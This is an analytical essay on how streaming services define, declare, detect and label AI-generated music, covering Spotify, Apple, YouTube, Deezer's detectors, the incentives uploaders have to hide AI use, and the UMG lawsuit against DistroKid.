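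This reading is hard to apply to a 2024 song by Randy Travis, the country singer who lost most of his voice to a stroke in 2013. His producer recorded another man singing and used AI to make the result sound like Travis. A human performed the lead vocal, but AI supplied the voice that listeners recognize, and IFPI's definition doesn't specify which of the two matters.

Pickr's *Spotify adds AI labels on suspected artists* argues that Spotify's badge creates an inequality, because stars such as Travis and Paul McCartney can use AI without being treated as AI artists. McCartney is a poor example if the song is "Now and Then", on which AI only cleaned up a recording. The complaint is stronger for Travis, but it concerns the use of AI in recordings, which a badge about an artist's identity isn't meant to address.

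AI drums are arguably a key part of a rock trio's record, because it would sound very different without drums. They probably aren't a key part of a folk song with a soft brush pattern. Two honest bands could therefore declare the same use of AI differently. A programmed drum machine needs no label because it isn't generative AI.

Nobody has lied about who the real producer is, so Spotify's badge doesn't apply to him. He might still fail to get the company's separate verification badge, which it withholds from profiles that appear mainly to represent "AI-generated or AI-persona artists". According to *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026), human artists who use AI as a tool can keep that badge if they present themselves authentically. But AI Musicpreneur complains that Spotify has never defined "primarily AI" and leaves the decision to its reviewers. The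 producer could end up with neither badge, which would tell listeners very little.

In four of the six cases, the recording would carry a label and the performer would not. The reverse would happen if a company hired a human singer and session band but presented an AI-generated woman as the star, much as Black Box presented Katrin Quinol in place of Martha Wash. Spotify's badge would apply, but the recording would need no AI label because people performed all of it.

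A rule meant both to prevent deception about performers and to help people avoid AI music therefore needs both labels and should keep them separate. If a single "AI artist" mark covered all these cases, listeners would wrongly conclude that Black Box's imagined successor used a synthetic voice. With two marks, people may take the absence of an AI Persona badge as proof that the music is human-made, but services can reduce that risk by showing both marks in the same place.

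### Small changes that avoid a label

Artists have reasons to avoid these labels. Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI, even when humans made it, according to the study in Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*. Spotify also leaves AI Personas out of its recommendations by default.

The easiest way to avoid the identity badge is to change the picture. Suppose Iris Quell's producer replaces her photorealistic portrait with a watercolor of the same woman, or with a photograph of a guitar. Her name, voice and story about busking in Brighton stay the same, and listeners would still take her for a real folk singer. But Spotify's definition requires a photorealistic human, so he can argue that the badge no longer applies. He could also hire a model and use real photographs of her, so that none of the artwork would be AI-generated.

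An uploader can also deliberately keep each profile below the audience threshold. Someone with 200 generated songs could release five under each of 40 invented names, and perhaps none of the profiles would reach the threshold. Spotify could counter this by combining the audiences of profiles that share an uploader, if distributors tell it which ones do.

Closing the portrait loophole requires a broader labeling trigger, based on how the name, biography and pictures together would appear to a newcomer. This is harder for reviewers than checking for lifelike faces, and it puts more anonymous musicians under suspicion, so those musicians need a way to prove privately that they are real people.

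For recordings, the words "lead", "key" and "primary" are vague. An uploader could have a person sing the chorus, describe the AI voice on the verses as a featured guest, and declare the track AI-Assisted. The definition doesn't cover tracks where a human and an AI voice share the lead. A drafter could fix this by setting a threshold, for example by classifying a track as AI-Generated if AI sings more than a quarter of the lead vocal. Any threshold is arbitrary, but it would let the uploader, the distributor and the service reach the same answer. For instruments, the rule could name the parts that always count, such as the main melody.

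Counting doesn't help with songwriting, because the labels in the July scheme leave out composition and lyrics. If someone asks an AI system for a melody, chords and lyrics, then hires a band to record the result, the track needs no label. Jones wrote every word of Monet's songs from her own life, but they would be labeled AI-Generated. A listener who avoids AI because she values a songwriter's experience would skip Monet's songs and play the band's.

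Adding songwriting to the labels would solve that, but it would be very hard to enforce. Nobody can hear whether a person or a chatbot suggested a rhyme, and many writers would be unsure what to declare. A more practical rule would leave lyrics out of the main label and tell listeners clearly that it covers only the recording.

### Two labels for a continuous range

Spotify made the most direct objection to sorting songs this way in September 2025, before the July labels existed. According to The Verge Today, the company said the industry should not be "forced to classify every song as either 'is AI' or 'not AI.'" The July scheme has a middle category but still groups very different recordings together.

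A recording with a larger share of parts performed by people can get the stronger label. When eight musicians play live behind an AI singer, people perform eight of the nine parts, but the song is AI-Generated. When a woman sings and plays guitar while AI supplies the bass, strings, horns and choir, she performs only two of the six parts, but the song could qualify as AI-Assisted if "substantially" is read generously.

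Listeners may not weigh all parts of a recording equally, however. Most Germans in Deezer's survey objected to using AI to replace a favorite act's voice, while many accepted it in mixing. That is a reasonable defense of the scheme's choice to base the label on the lead vocal. The survey offers much less support for treating an AI guitar or drum part the same way.

The other reply is that listeners need a simple label. IFPI and the RIAA promise an "immediately understandable and easily scalable" approach, and Smithsonian Magazine compares their labels to those for explicit lyrics. Tim Ingham, the founder of Music Business Worldwide, argued a month earlier that a label for AI content could be just as obvious. Explicit labels are useful even though they, too, cover a wide range, from one swear word to a whole album of them.

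The explicit-content marker is an imperfect model for AI labels. Anyone can check the marker by playing the song, but few people can check a claim about AI drums by ear. The marker also covers only one kind of fact, while "AI-Generated" may mean that software sang the lead, played a key part or made everything, and different people may care about different uses.

Labels can keep those facts separate and still be simple. "AI vocals", "AI instruments" and "Fully AI" are as short as the proposed terms, and the voluntary AI Credits that Spotify shows for some songs already list AI use by role. IFPI and the RIAA say they expect to offer fans more information as adoption grows. Labels by role would look more cluttered on a small screen, and a service that wants to filter tracks or pay for them differently would still have to decide which roles count. But the live band with the AI singer would get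 an accurate label, and the band with AI drums could declare "AI instruments" without deciding whether its drums are "key".

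## Decide who declares AI use

Somebody has to apply the definition of AI use to each release. Most services rely on self-declaration, in which the uploader, label or distributor states whether a release uses AI. This makes sense because the people who made a recording know how they made it, but they may also lose money by admitting that they used AI.

### How a declaration travels

Suppose Iris Quell's producer decides to disclose the AI use on her folk album. His answers on the distributor's upload form reach listeners only if the distributor passes them on as metadata and each service reads and displays them. DDEX metadata can carry a credit for each kind of AI use, and Spotify names three kinds: vocals, instrumentation and post-production. Apple has its own format with different categories.

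If the form asks only "Did you use AI?", the distributor can't fill in those separate credits, because a yes could refer to Iris's voice, the guitar or the cover portrait. The form has to ask about each of these and about the lyrics, which Apple has a tag for but Spotify's list doesn't include.

The format is fairly new. DDEX, the consortium behind it, has set music metadata standards since 2006 and announced a working group on AI in April 2025, according to Water & Music's *Who's responsible for labeling AI music?*. An earlier DDEX standard, for the data behind voice searches, took two years to put into use, which was fast for the music industry. Venable's *The Infrastructure Challenge* (2026) cites distribution executive Andreea Gleeson's argument that this commercial and technical infrastructure is now the industry's main difficulty with AI.

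Uploaders were careless with metadata long before AI. A UK government report on streaming found that distributors open to anyone do minimal checks on data, and that do-it-yourself artists have little incentive to supply complete information. Those findings concern ordinary credits, and declarations of AI use will probably be less complete because, unlike credits, they can seriously disadvantage the artist who gives them.

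Apple's documentation for distributors treats a blank answer as a declaration that no AI was used: "If omitted, none is assumed." Apple therefore can't tell apart a human folk singer, an uploader who skipped the question and one who is hiding AI use. Requiring everyone to choose yes or no would be better, because a service can fairly punish a false "no" as a lie, whereas a skipped box may be an oversight.

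### Apple's Transparency Tags

Apple announced its tags in a newsletter to labels and distributors on March 4, 2026. Providers could use them immediately and would have to use them for new deliveries at some later point, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags*. A tag applies when AI generated "a material portion" of one of four things:

- **Artwork:** still or moving cover art, for a whole album.
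- **Track:** the sound recording, song by song.
- **Composition:** the lyrics or other parts of the songwriting.
- **Music Video:** the pictures in a video.

One release can carry several tags. The Composition tag covers AI songwriting, which the record industry's July labels do not. The Artwork tag would apply to Iris's portrait on the album cover, but also to an AI-generated landscape on a real singer's album, so it doesn't show whether the performer exists.

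Apple left it to providers to judge what counts as AI-generated. PPC Land (2026) found no step in Apple's published specification for checking those judgments, and noted that it described the tags as optional. Anthony (2026), in *Apple's New AI Transparency Tags Could Make the Situation Worse*, objected that Apple seemed to be running two systems at once, a compulsory one in which leaving out a tag is a breach and an optional one in which leaving it out means "no AI".

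On August 20, Apple partly answered the question of who declares AI use by telling partners that they "will be required" to tag any content in which AI created a material portion, including anything "primarily derived from" a generative AI service. *Apple Music will soon get visible labels for AI-generated content* (Mendes, 2026) reported that Apple promised in the same email to show listeners the tags as "Made With AI" labels "later this year". *Apple Music Will Also Now Label AI-Generated Songs* (Stereogum, 2026) noted that Apple gave no date. The labels do not appear to have launched by early December.

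Apple also does not appear to have announced a penalty for omitting a tag. It could impose one, because its quality team reviews deliveries, issues tickets and may reject content. But the guidelines Apple calls most critical cover things a reviewer can check by looking or listening, such as artist names, explicit-content markings and sound quality. Apple could use its own detector to point reviewers to missing tags.

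### Spotify's credits and YouTube's form

Spotify announced support for the DDEX disclosures in September 2025 and listed 19 partners, including DistroKid, CD Baby and Believe. In April 2026 it began testing AI tags in song credits, but only for songs whose artists had disclosed AI use through a label or distributor, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules*.

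Spotify promised in 2025 that the credits were not about "down-ranking tracks for disclosing information about how they were made". That promise keeps the risk of disclosing AI use low. However, it covers only tracks, and Spotify has since left AI Personas out of its recommendations by default. A musician with an invented face might reasonably worry that disclosing AI vocals would lead to a review of their profile.

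YouTube requires uploaders themselves to turn on an "altered content" setting in YouTube Studio when they publish realistic material that AI generated or significantly changed. YouTube introduced the tool in March 2024, and PPC Land dates the compulsory rule to May 21, 2025. YouTube can also add a label itself, and creators who repeatedly fail to disclose risk losing the video or their share of advertising income.

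The disclosure applies only to realistic content, so a lifelike video of Iris singing on Brighton beach needs it but a cartoon rabbit's video doesn't. Her album, though, would normally reach YouTube Music through the distributor, as it reaches other services, so her producer wouldn't see the YouTube Studio form for it.

| | Apple Transparency Tags | Spotify AI Credits | YouTube altered content |
|---|---|---|---|
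| Who declares | Label or distributor | Artist, through the label or distributor | Uploader |
| What it covers | Recording, composition, artwork, video | Vocals, instrumentation, post-production | Realistic synthetic or altered material |
| Compulsory? | Yes, under the August 2026 email | No | Yes |
| If nobody declares | Apple assumes no AI | No credit appears | YouTube may add a label |
| Visible to the audience | Promised for late 2026 | In testing since April 2026 | Yes |
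| Penalty for hiding | None announced | None announced | Removal, or loss of advertising income |

### When hiding pays

Let L be the income an uploader loses by declaring AI use, F the penalty if a service catches him hiding it, and p the chance that it does. Declaring costs him L for certain. Hiding costs nothing if he gets away with it. If he doesn't, the service treats the track as AI anyway, so he loses L and pays F as well. The expected cost of hiding is therefore p(L + F), and hiding pays when that is less than L:

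(1 − p)L > pF

With L = $500 and F = $200, the two sides are equal when p = 500 ÷ 700, or about 71%. An uploader who cares only about money will hide AI use unless the service catches more than 71% of hidden AI tracks. This threshold depends heavily on the amounts chosen.

| Income lost by declaring (L) | Penalty (F) | Hiding pays unless p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $200 | 20% |
| $500 | $200 | 71% |
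| $5,000 | $200 | 96% |
| $500 | $0 | 100% |
| $500 | $2,000 | 20% |

If a service finds undisclosed AI use in a track and only corrects the label, with no penalty, uploaders gain by hiding it unless detection is certain. This seems to be Apple's position until it announces a penalty.

The first three rows show why harsher treatment of declared music makes declarations less trustworthy. If a label puts off only a few listeners, L is small and modest checks are enough. L grows if declared tracks lose their recommendations, and it becomes a track's entire income if they lose their royalties. Tidal announced in June 2026 that fully AI-generated recordings would earn nothing, according to Interspace Music's *RIAA, IFPI Lead Push for AI Labels on Streaming Platforms*. A service that raises L tenfold has to raise F tenfold or catch far more people to keep declarations honest.

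Distributors can raise L before a track reaches any service. TuneCore and CD Baby reject fully AI-generated tracks, according to Water & Music, so an uploader who declares one on their forms can't release it through them. The uploader can lie or use a distributor that accepts such tracks.

The formula assumes that an uploader caught hiding AI use loses all of L, but a service may catch him only after months of payments. Suppose he has collected half of the $500 by then. He keeps $250, pays the $200 penalty and is still $50 better off than if he had declared, even if he was certain to be caught. A penalty should therefore start by taking back what the track earned while its declaration was false.

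Services could also raise p without better detectors by looking at accounts instead of single tracks. If a detector has a 10% chance of catching any one hidden track, it has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, chance of catching at least one of an uploader's 20 hidden tracks, and one catch could prompt a check of all 20. The real figure would be lower, because a detector that misses one song from a generator will tend to miss others like it. The uploader could also avoid the wider check by spreading the songs over 20 accounts, unless the distributor links accounts that share a bank account.

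Money isn't everyone's only motive. Telisha "Nikki" Jones talks openly about using Suno for Xania Monet's songs, and the publicity helped her get a record deal, so L may have been negative for her. Water & Music argues that even honest artists have no incentive to disclose because they can expect a backlash. Jones is an unusual counterexample, since most musicians who used AI strings on one song have less to gain from publicity than she did.

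The same penalty affects people very differently. A band with ten years of recordings on one account would dread a suspension, but a spammer who opened an account last week would open another, so for him F is close to the price of a new subscription. This is one reason to require distributors to do more than forward the answers.

### Letting the software declare

The AI generator could declare AI use instead of the uploader. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group backed by Adobe and Microsoft, has a format for this. Suno would attach a cryptographically signed record to each song, stating that AI created it. If a musician then added vocals in an editing program such as Pro Tools, the program would add its own signed entry and list the Suno song as an ingredient. A distributor's system could read the record and fill in the DDEX fields without asking anyone.

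With this method, uploaders can't hide AI use just by keeping quiet; they have to remove the record. But removing it is easy, and ordinary editing can strip it by accident. Water & Music points out that every company in the chain, from the generator to the streaming service, would have to preserve the record. EU law has required older generators to mark their output since December 2, 2026, which should help, but a missing record still wouldn't show that people made the song.

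### Universal's suit against DistroKid

DistroKid has more than four million artists and says it handles about 40% of the world's new releases. Universal Music Group sued it in federal court in Delaware on September 15, 2026, and Law360's *UMG Says DistroKid Is Copyright-Infringing 'AI-Slop Pipeline'* takes its title from the complaint. *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit* (Boles, 2026) describes the arguments on both sides.

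Universal mainly accuses DistroKid of copyright infringement and deception. It says DistroKid kept distributing unauthorized sped-up and slowed-down versions of Universal's recordings, and continued sending tracks to other services after acknowledging that it lacked the rights. It also says DistroKid poses as an ally against AI "slop" while flooding the services with it. The complaint lists 1,000 recordings, so damages could reach $150 million at the legal maximum of $150,000 each for willful infringement.

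Universal also argues that DistroKid tolerates unauthorized uploads to inflate its catalog and market value (Houghton, 2026, *UMG Sues DistroKid For Alleged AI 'Slop' and Copyright Theft*). The private equity firm CVC had agreed in July to buy a majority stake, which Houghton puts at $2 billion.

On December 4, DistroKid asked the court to dismiss the case. It calls the claim that it lacks adequate filtering "flat-out wrong" and says Universal sued to "hobble" a competitor. Its main arguments are these:

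- Universal identifies five instances in which DistroKid kept distributing tracks that the streaming services had not flagged, out of tens of millions of recordings.
- DistroKid charges a flat fee, so it earns nothing extra when a customer uploads more.
- Universal has about 35% of the recorded-music market and would gain more from inflated streams than a distributor would.
- Universal owns distributors too, including CD Baby and FUGA, and the same objections would apply to them.

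DistroKid's flat fee is a fair answer to the criticism that it profits from each upload. It is a weaker answer to the criticism about market value, because a buyer may pay more for a company with more customers and more music. A flat fee also means a spammer pays nothing extra for the thousandth upload.

The argument about market share works only if the inflated streams are of Universal's own recordings. In a pro-rata pool of $1,000, a company with 35,000 of 100,000 streams gets $350. If other people's fake tracks add 25,000 streams, the company gets $280. The largest rights holder loses the most money from this dilution.

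Boles cites a report on 1,551 AI-made tracks submitted to charts in the first quarter of 2026, which found that DistroKid had distributed 75.8% of them, nearly twice its claimed share of new music. This doesn't show that DistroKid was negligent, because CD Baby and TuneCore turn away fully AI-generated tracks, and an open, flat-fee distributor is the obvious alternative for the people who make them.

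Universal's brief opposing the motion is due on January 15, 2027, and DistroKid's response on February 5. At this stage the court considers only whether the allegations, if true, would support a legal claim. Even a full ruling might offer little guidance on checking AI declarations, because the infringement claim concerns altered copies of existing recordings, and Universal says the suit "is not about" clearly labeled AI music.

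In an earlier case, Universal, ABKCO and Concord sued Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore in New York in November 2024 for at least $500 million (UMG Recordings, *Complaint for Copyright Infringement*, 2024). MusicRadar noted that Believe's terms, like DistroKid's, in effect make the user responsible for copyright violations. The parties settled in April 2026 on undisclosed terms, so the case did not resolve who is responsible.

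### What distributors should answer for

Making distributors liable for everything they deliver would encourage them to remove music too readily. In October, DistroKid confirmed that it had pulled a few recordings after claims from Universal. ROMBO Magazine's *DistroKid Removes Independent Artists' Albums Amid UMG Copyright Suit* (2026) reports that Josh Sahunta, an independent artist in Nashville, had royalties frozen without learning what he had supposedly infringed. Smith (2026), in *DistroKid Extends Reply Deadline, Pulls Tracks Amid UMG Suit*, asked how many of the removed tracks had nothing to do with AI.

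But distributors may know more than they pass on. *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Universal and Sony asked a court in October to make DistroKid reveal the scale of its AI uploads as evidence for their case against Suno. Boles describes a dispute over DistroKid's AI-detection records. If a distributor's own detector flags AI use that the uploader denied, the distributor shouldn't be able to pass on the denial and later blame the uploader.

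American payola law offers a workable standard, since it requires radio stations to use reasonable diligence to find out about payments. A rule for streaming could give each party the duty it is able to carry out:

- The uploader answers yes or no for the vocals, instruments, lyrics and artwork, and states whether the performer is a real person. A false answer costs the uploader the track's past royalties.
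- The distributor refuses incomplete forms, sends the answers on unchanged and keeps a copy. If its own evidence contradicts an answer, it asks the uploader for an explanation before delivering the track.
- The streaming service reads the answers and shows them, and it treats a blank on an old release as unknown.

A distributor that did all this would not be liable if an uploader deceived it, but one that never asked, or that ignored its own records, would be liable.

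## Check declarations with detectors, and correct errors

Whether people declare AI use honestly depends a lot on their chance of getting caught. In the earlier example, with $500 at stake and a $200 penalty, hiding AI use was profitable unless the service caught more than 71% of hidden AI tracks. Services rely largely on detectors to catch these tracks. But detectors also flag some human musicians, so a rule that uses detectors needs a process for musicians to get wrong labels removed.

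### How a detector learns

Most music generators have two parts. One works out the music in a compressed code, and the other, a decoder, turns that code into sound. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, reasoned that software could recognize a decoder's output more easily than a generator's musical style. The three work for Deezer's research group, and they built their detector in four steps:

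1. They took 25,000 real tracks in 16 genres from the Free Music Archive, an open collection.
2. They ran each track through nine versions of the encoding and decoding software that generators use. This gave them nine reconstructions of every song, with the same tune and file quality as the original.
3. They trained a small neural network on snippets lasting 0.8 seconds, half of them real and half reconstructed. The network received each snippet as a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is over time.
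4. They tested the network on songs they had kept out of the training.

Reconstructing the same songs gives the human and AI examples the same mix of genres. If the human examples were mostly classical and the AI examples mostly rap, the network could score well just by recognizing classical music.

The best version was right 99.8% of the time. It also recognized 99.9% of 2,500 snippets from MusicGen, a generator whose songs it had never processed. But MusicGen uses one of the decoders from the training set, which makes the second result less impressive.

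### What it picks up

A decoder stretches a short list of numbers into the tens of thousands of values that make up each second of sound. Many decoders do this in stages, each of which inserts zeros between the numbers and then smooths the result with a short filter. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), also from Deezer's researchers, proves that inserting zeros repeats the sound's whole frequency pattern at higher frequencies. The original pattern has a peak at zero frequency, so every copy adds another small peak, and the filter is too short to remove them all.

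The number of peaks depends on the decoder's design. A stage that lengthens the list by a factor of k leaves ⌊k/2⌋ + 1 peaks (half of k, rounded down, plus one), so a factor of 8 leaves 5. Encodec, a widely used decoder, lengthens the list by factors of 8, 5, 4 and 2 in turn, for a total factor of 320, and leaves 161 peaks.

To check whether the training music affected the peaks, the researchers trained another decoder four times, on three collections of music and with different random starting values. The peaks appeared in the same places every time. This explains how a detector can work across genres, and why Deezer can often tell which generator made a track.

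The researchers then built a very simple detector. It averages the frequency spectrum over the whole track, which smooths out the melody, and looks for small peaks in a band of high frequencies.

Some detectors look for regular rhythms, repeated melodies, smooth vocals and polished mixing, according to *What Is an AI False Positive*, a guide from the distributor iMusician. Human producers often aim for these qualities, so a detector that relies on them is more likely to flag human music.

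### Generators it has not met

For commercial generators, Deezer's researchers used *SONICS* (2024), a dataset of AI tracks from Suno and Udio that last between 32 and 240 seconds. The dataset sorts them into "full", "mostly" and "half" fake. These names are misleading because they describe how much of the lyrics and musical style came from AI, and none of the songs mixes human and AI recordings.

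The table compares the percentage of tracks identified correctly by the simple Deezer detector and by SpecTTTra, a much larger detector from the SONICS project. The two tests used different human songs, so small differences in their scores mean little.

| Tracks | Version used in training? | Deezer's simple detector | SpecTTTra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v3.5 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Udio 130 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
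| Suno v3 | No | 100% | 96% |
| Suno v2 | No | 99.9% | 78% |
| Udio 32 | No | 39.8% | 96% |
| Human music | – | 99.97% | 99% |

Deezer's researchers suspect the peaks moved because Udio changed its decoder between the two versions. Any generator's developer could make a similar change at any time, for reasons unrelated to detection.

Editing a track after generation can also lower a detector's accuracy, sometimes severely. Afchar and colleagues found that their detector usually failed by classifying a track as human when it found no familiar traces of generation, so an unflagged track may still be synthetic.

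Retraining on new examples restored the accuracy, and the researchers recommend regular updates, as with antivirus software. Deezer extends its detector to new generators once it has sample tracks from them. Its researchers have also worked on detector design. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that stays accurate on some kinds of edited audio.

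*IncrementDET* (2026) addresses the shortage of examples. In 12 rounds of tests, each with one generator left out of the training, its detector caught an average of 68% of the missing generator's tracks while wrongly flagging 5% of human music. It still caught 65.8% when trained on only 50 tracks from each of the other generators. That is encouraging for a small company that wants to build a detector, but a 5% error rate is too high for a service that receives tens of thousands of human tracks a day.

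### Human music it has not met

Accuracy on unfamiliar human music matters more to musicians, and the newest tests suggest that it is a serious weakness.

In *MUSEBENCH*, Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) assembled 361,166 tracks, including songs from ten generators, and tested 11 detectors. Five of them scored between 99.5% and 99.8% on a mix of human and AI tracks like those in their training. The researchers then took the detectors they had trained and tested them on 8,672 human tracks that musicians had uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010. Four of the five wrongly flagged more than 40% of these tracks as AI, and the fifth flagged 20.2%.

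The Deezer researchers' method did best, at 94.4%. Liu and colleagues note that this may partly reflect a bias toward labeling tracks as human, since the method also missed many tracks from unfamiliar generators. This bias is reasonable when a wrong flag costs a musician her income, but it means the service will miss more AI music.

They also tested two commercial products on a smaller sample. Ircam Amplify missed 28.9% of AI tracks, while Resemble AI, known mainly for detecting fake speech, wrongly flagged 70.8% of human tracks as AI. A distributor that buys a detector should first test it on its own musicians' recordings.

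Oh (2026), in *ArtifactBench*, found a similar gap with the public code from Deezer's research. The code wrongly flagged 2% of human tracks from the Free Music Archive and 21% of human recordings from the web that Oh included as difficult cases. The second figure is rough because only 73 such recordings were available. Oh also stresses that the public code is not the detector Deezer runs on its service.

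### Tracks that are partly AI

To check the record industry's July labels, a detector must separate AI-Generated from AI-Assisted tracks, but most detectors learn only to separate fully AI music from fully human music.

Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *How Much AI Is in This Track?*, took 240 professional recordings with separate files for each instrument and replaced some instruments with AI reconstructions, in every combination, to produce 21,212 mixes. Their detector was more than 99.9% accurate on wholly human and wholly AI tracks. On the mixes, its typical score stayed near 0.05 out of 1 until AI supplied more than half of the sound's energy, and reached about 0.97 only when AI supplied more than 90%.

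A detector's score reflects how strongly the audio resembles its examples, so a score of 0.1 doesn't mean that a track is 10% AI. Likewise, "93% human", the example in *Human Enough?* (King, 2026), doesn't mean that AI made the other 7%. King warns that platforms can treat such a score as a verdict.

Detection also varied by instrument. AI drums and guitars left clear traces, vocals left weaker ones, and the bass was almost undetectable. Deezer's own researchers found the same imbalance in *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal et al., 2026), which mixed real and reconstructed parts at equal volume. A standard detector flagged 98.7% of the tracks with a real singer and an AI backing, but only 55.3% of those with an AI singer and a real backing.

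This is a problem for the July labels, under which an AI lead vocal is one of the surest signs of an AI-Generated track. An uploader who puts an AI voice over a live band has roughly a 45% chance of going undetected. If an honest declaration would lose him $500 and the penalty for a false one is $200, he would still gain on average by declaring no AI use.

Both teams are developing better methods. Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues trained a detector to estimate AI's share of the sound energy, with an average error of about 8 percentage points. Rigaud and colleagues built separate classifiers for the voice and the backing, but still had the most trouble telling a real singer over an AI backing from a wholly AI track. Both teams used reconstructions of human performances, which may be easier or harder to detect than new parts from Suno. For now, a service shouldn't use a detector alone to choose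 between the two July labels.

### Deezer's detector at work

Deezer says its detector has been in place since January 2025, although Manuel Moussallam, its head of research, told TechRadar he thought a first version dated from September 2023. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), the detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. Billboard uses the detector to identify AI songs on its charts. On its sales page, *Detect AI music*, Deezer also offers it to distributors and to the societies that collect songwriters' royalties.

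The simple public detector came close to those rates in its makers' own tests on familiar generators, but it did much worse in the two outside tests on unfamiliar human music. The private detector has far more data, since it processes over 150,000 deliveries a day, and it may be stricter about what it flags. Either difference could plausibly explain the gap. But Deezer earns money from the product, and outside researchers cannot examine it. A rule that relies on any private detector should require its owner to let an independent tester run it on human music that the owner did not choose.

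Deezer applies its tag to whole albums, which it says reduces errors further. Whether it does depends on how many flagged songs trigger the tag. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one human track in 1,000. If a single flag is enough, the chance of wrongly tagging a human album of ten songs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%, ten times the chance for a single track. If most of the songs must be flagged, the chance is close to zero, unless something about the artist's sound sets off the detector on every song.

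### How many flags are wrong

The share of flags that are wrong depends on how much AI music arrives as well as on the detector. If a service receives A AI tracks and H human tracks, catches a share r of the AI ones and wrongly flags a share f of the human ones, then:

share of flags that are wrong = (H × f) ÷ (H × f + A × r)

If a platform receives 100,000 uploads a day and 44% are AI, a detector that catches 98% of AI tracks and has a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 44,000 × 0.98 = 43,120 AI tracks and 56,000 × 0.001 = 56 human ones. Only about one flag in 770 is wrong, but 56 a day adds up to more than 20,000 tracks by human musicians wrongly labeled as AI each year.

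If only 1% of uploads are AI, the same detector flags 980 AI tracks and 99 human ones, so about one flag in eleven is wrong.

| AI share of 100,000 uploads | False positive rate | AI tracks flagged | Human tracks flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 0.01% | 43,120 | 6 | 0.01% |
| 44% | 0.1% | 43,120 | 56 | 0.13% |
| 44% | 5% | 43,120 | 2,800 | 6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 980 | 10 | 1% |
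| 1% | 0.1% | 980 | 99 | 9% |
| 1% | 5% | 980 | 4,950 | 83% |

Some distributors and catalogs can realistically have a low share of AI music. TuneCore and CD Baby refuse wholly AI tracks, so they probably receive fewer of them than DistroKid does, and a larger share of their flags will be wrong even if they use the same detector. In a catalog of 1980s albums, every flag would be wrong. Services can avoid those errors by matching the audio with earlier releases, as Gramophone's engineer did with Joyce Hatto's discs, and exempting anything that predates music generators.

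A detector also misses some AI tracks. In the first example 880 get through, about 1.5% of all the unflagged music.

If the uploader declares AI use, the service can show that declaration whatever the detector finds. If the uploader denies it and the detector agrees, the service doesn't need to act. If the uploader leaves the question blank and the detector flags the track, the service can say that it suspects AI use, as Chinese platforms must. The hardest case is when the uploader denies AI use but the detector flags the track. A person should review the evidence before the service disputes the denial, because the musician may be telling the truth.

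### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal that a generator's maker deliberately hides in the audio. A human recording is very unlikely to contain that exact signal by chance, so checking for a watermark should produce far fewer false accusations than using a detector, which relies on traces the generator leaves by accident.

Watermark detection works only for generators that add a watermark and whose makers let services read it. Songs made before the watermark existed don't have it, and nobody can force every freely available model to include it. Afchar and colleagues suggest that watermarks could stop most ordinary users from spreading unlicensed AI music, though they call the technique "far from flawless". iMusician notes that AI music usually carries no built-in sign of its origin. That should change in Europe, where the duty to mark AI output now covers older tools too.

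A watermark doesn't show which label a track needs, because the signal might come from AI-generated strings behind a human singer. A sensible service would check for a watermark first, run its detector on tracks without one, and accept appeals in both cases.

### Verifying the human instead

The "Verified by Spotify" badge, launched on April 30, 2026, instead marks artists whom the company believes to be authentic. It replaced the old "verified" mark. Spotify admitted that the word "verified" "came to suggest more than the checkmark was designed to represent", according to Music Business Worldwide.

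Before giving an artist its badge, Spotify looks for steady listening over time, compliance with its rules, and signs of a real artist, such as concert dates. Human reviewers weigh this evidence. The badge went to hundreds of thousands of artists, most of them independent, and Spotify says they include more than 99% of the artists listeners actively search for.

That 99% covers a small part of the catalog, since Spotify has millions of artist profiles. According to a Spotify help page found by AI Musicpreneur, an artist needs 10,000 monthly listeners over three months and 1,000 followers to qualify for the badge. A real folk singer with 800 monthly listeners can't qualify, however many concerts she plays. Spotify also gives low priority to people who make background music, and says artists without the badge may still receive it later.

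The badge therefore says quite a lot about the artists who have it and almost nothing about the rest. Nor does it certify how anyone made the music, because a verified artist can use AI as a tool. Listeners could easily misread the absence of any of these marks:

| Mark | What it tells a listener | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer's AI tag | The detector found signs of AI generation on the album | People made the music, or the detector missed it because the generator was unfamiliar or only some parts were AI |
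| Spotify's AI Persona badge | The artist or Spotify's reviewers say that the public identity is an AI-generated person | The artist is real, or the profile is too small, not yet reviewed or not photorealistic |
| Verified by Spotify | Reviewers saw signs of a real artist with a steady audience | The artist is too new or too little known, makes background music, awaits review or is synthetic |

Houghton (2026) says in *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* that some unlabeled AI tracks had millions of plays. Lee reported that the unlabeled acts included well-known ones on Deezer, which has the best-known detector. A service should explain in its app that a missing AI label means only that the service has not detected AI, not that a person made the track.

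Some businesses want to mark human recordings directly. According to iMusician, the music store Traxsource puts an "H" on music that it identifies as human-made. This could help musicians prove their work is their own. But the store has to judge every track, and a human producer whose music doesn't get an "H" is in the same position as the unverified folk singer.

### Why a score cannot show whether a performer exists

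Decoder traces are evidence about how somebody made a sound file. They contain no information about who appears on the artist's profile.

Even a perfect detector of AI audio can't establish whether a performer exists. If Iris Quell's producer hired a session singer and a guitarist to record her album, the detector would correctly find no AI in the audio, even though Iris isn't a real person. It would also correctly flag Suno songs that a real woman released under her own name.

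Better detectors wouldn't help, because both results would be right. Matching the voice with known singers wouldn't solve the problem either, because the voice used for Iris belongs to a real session singer.

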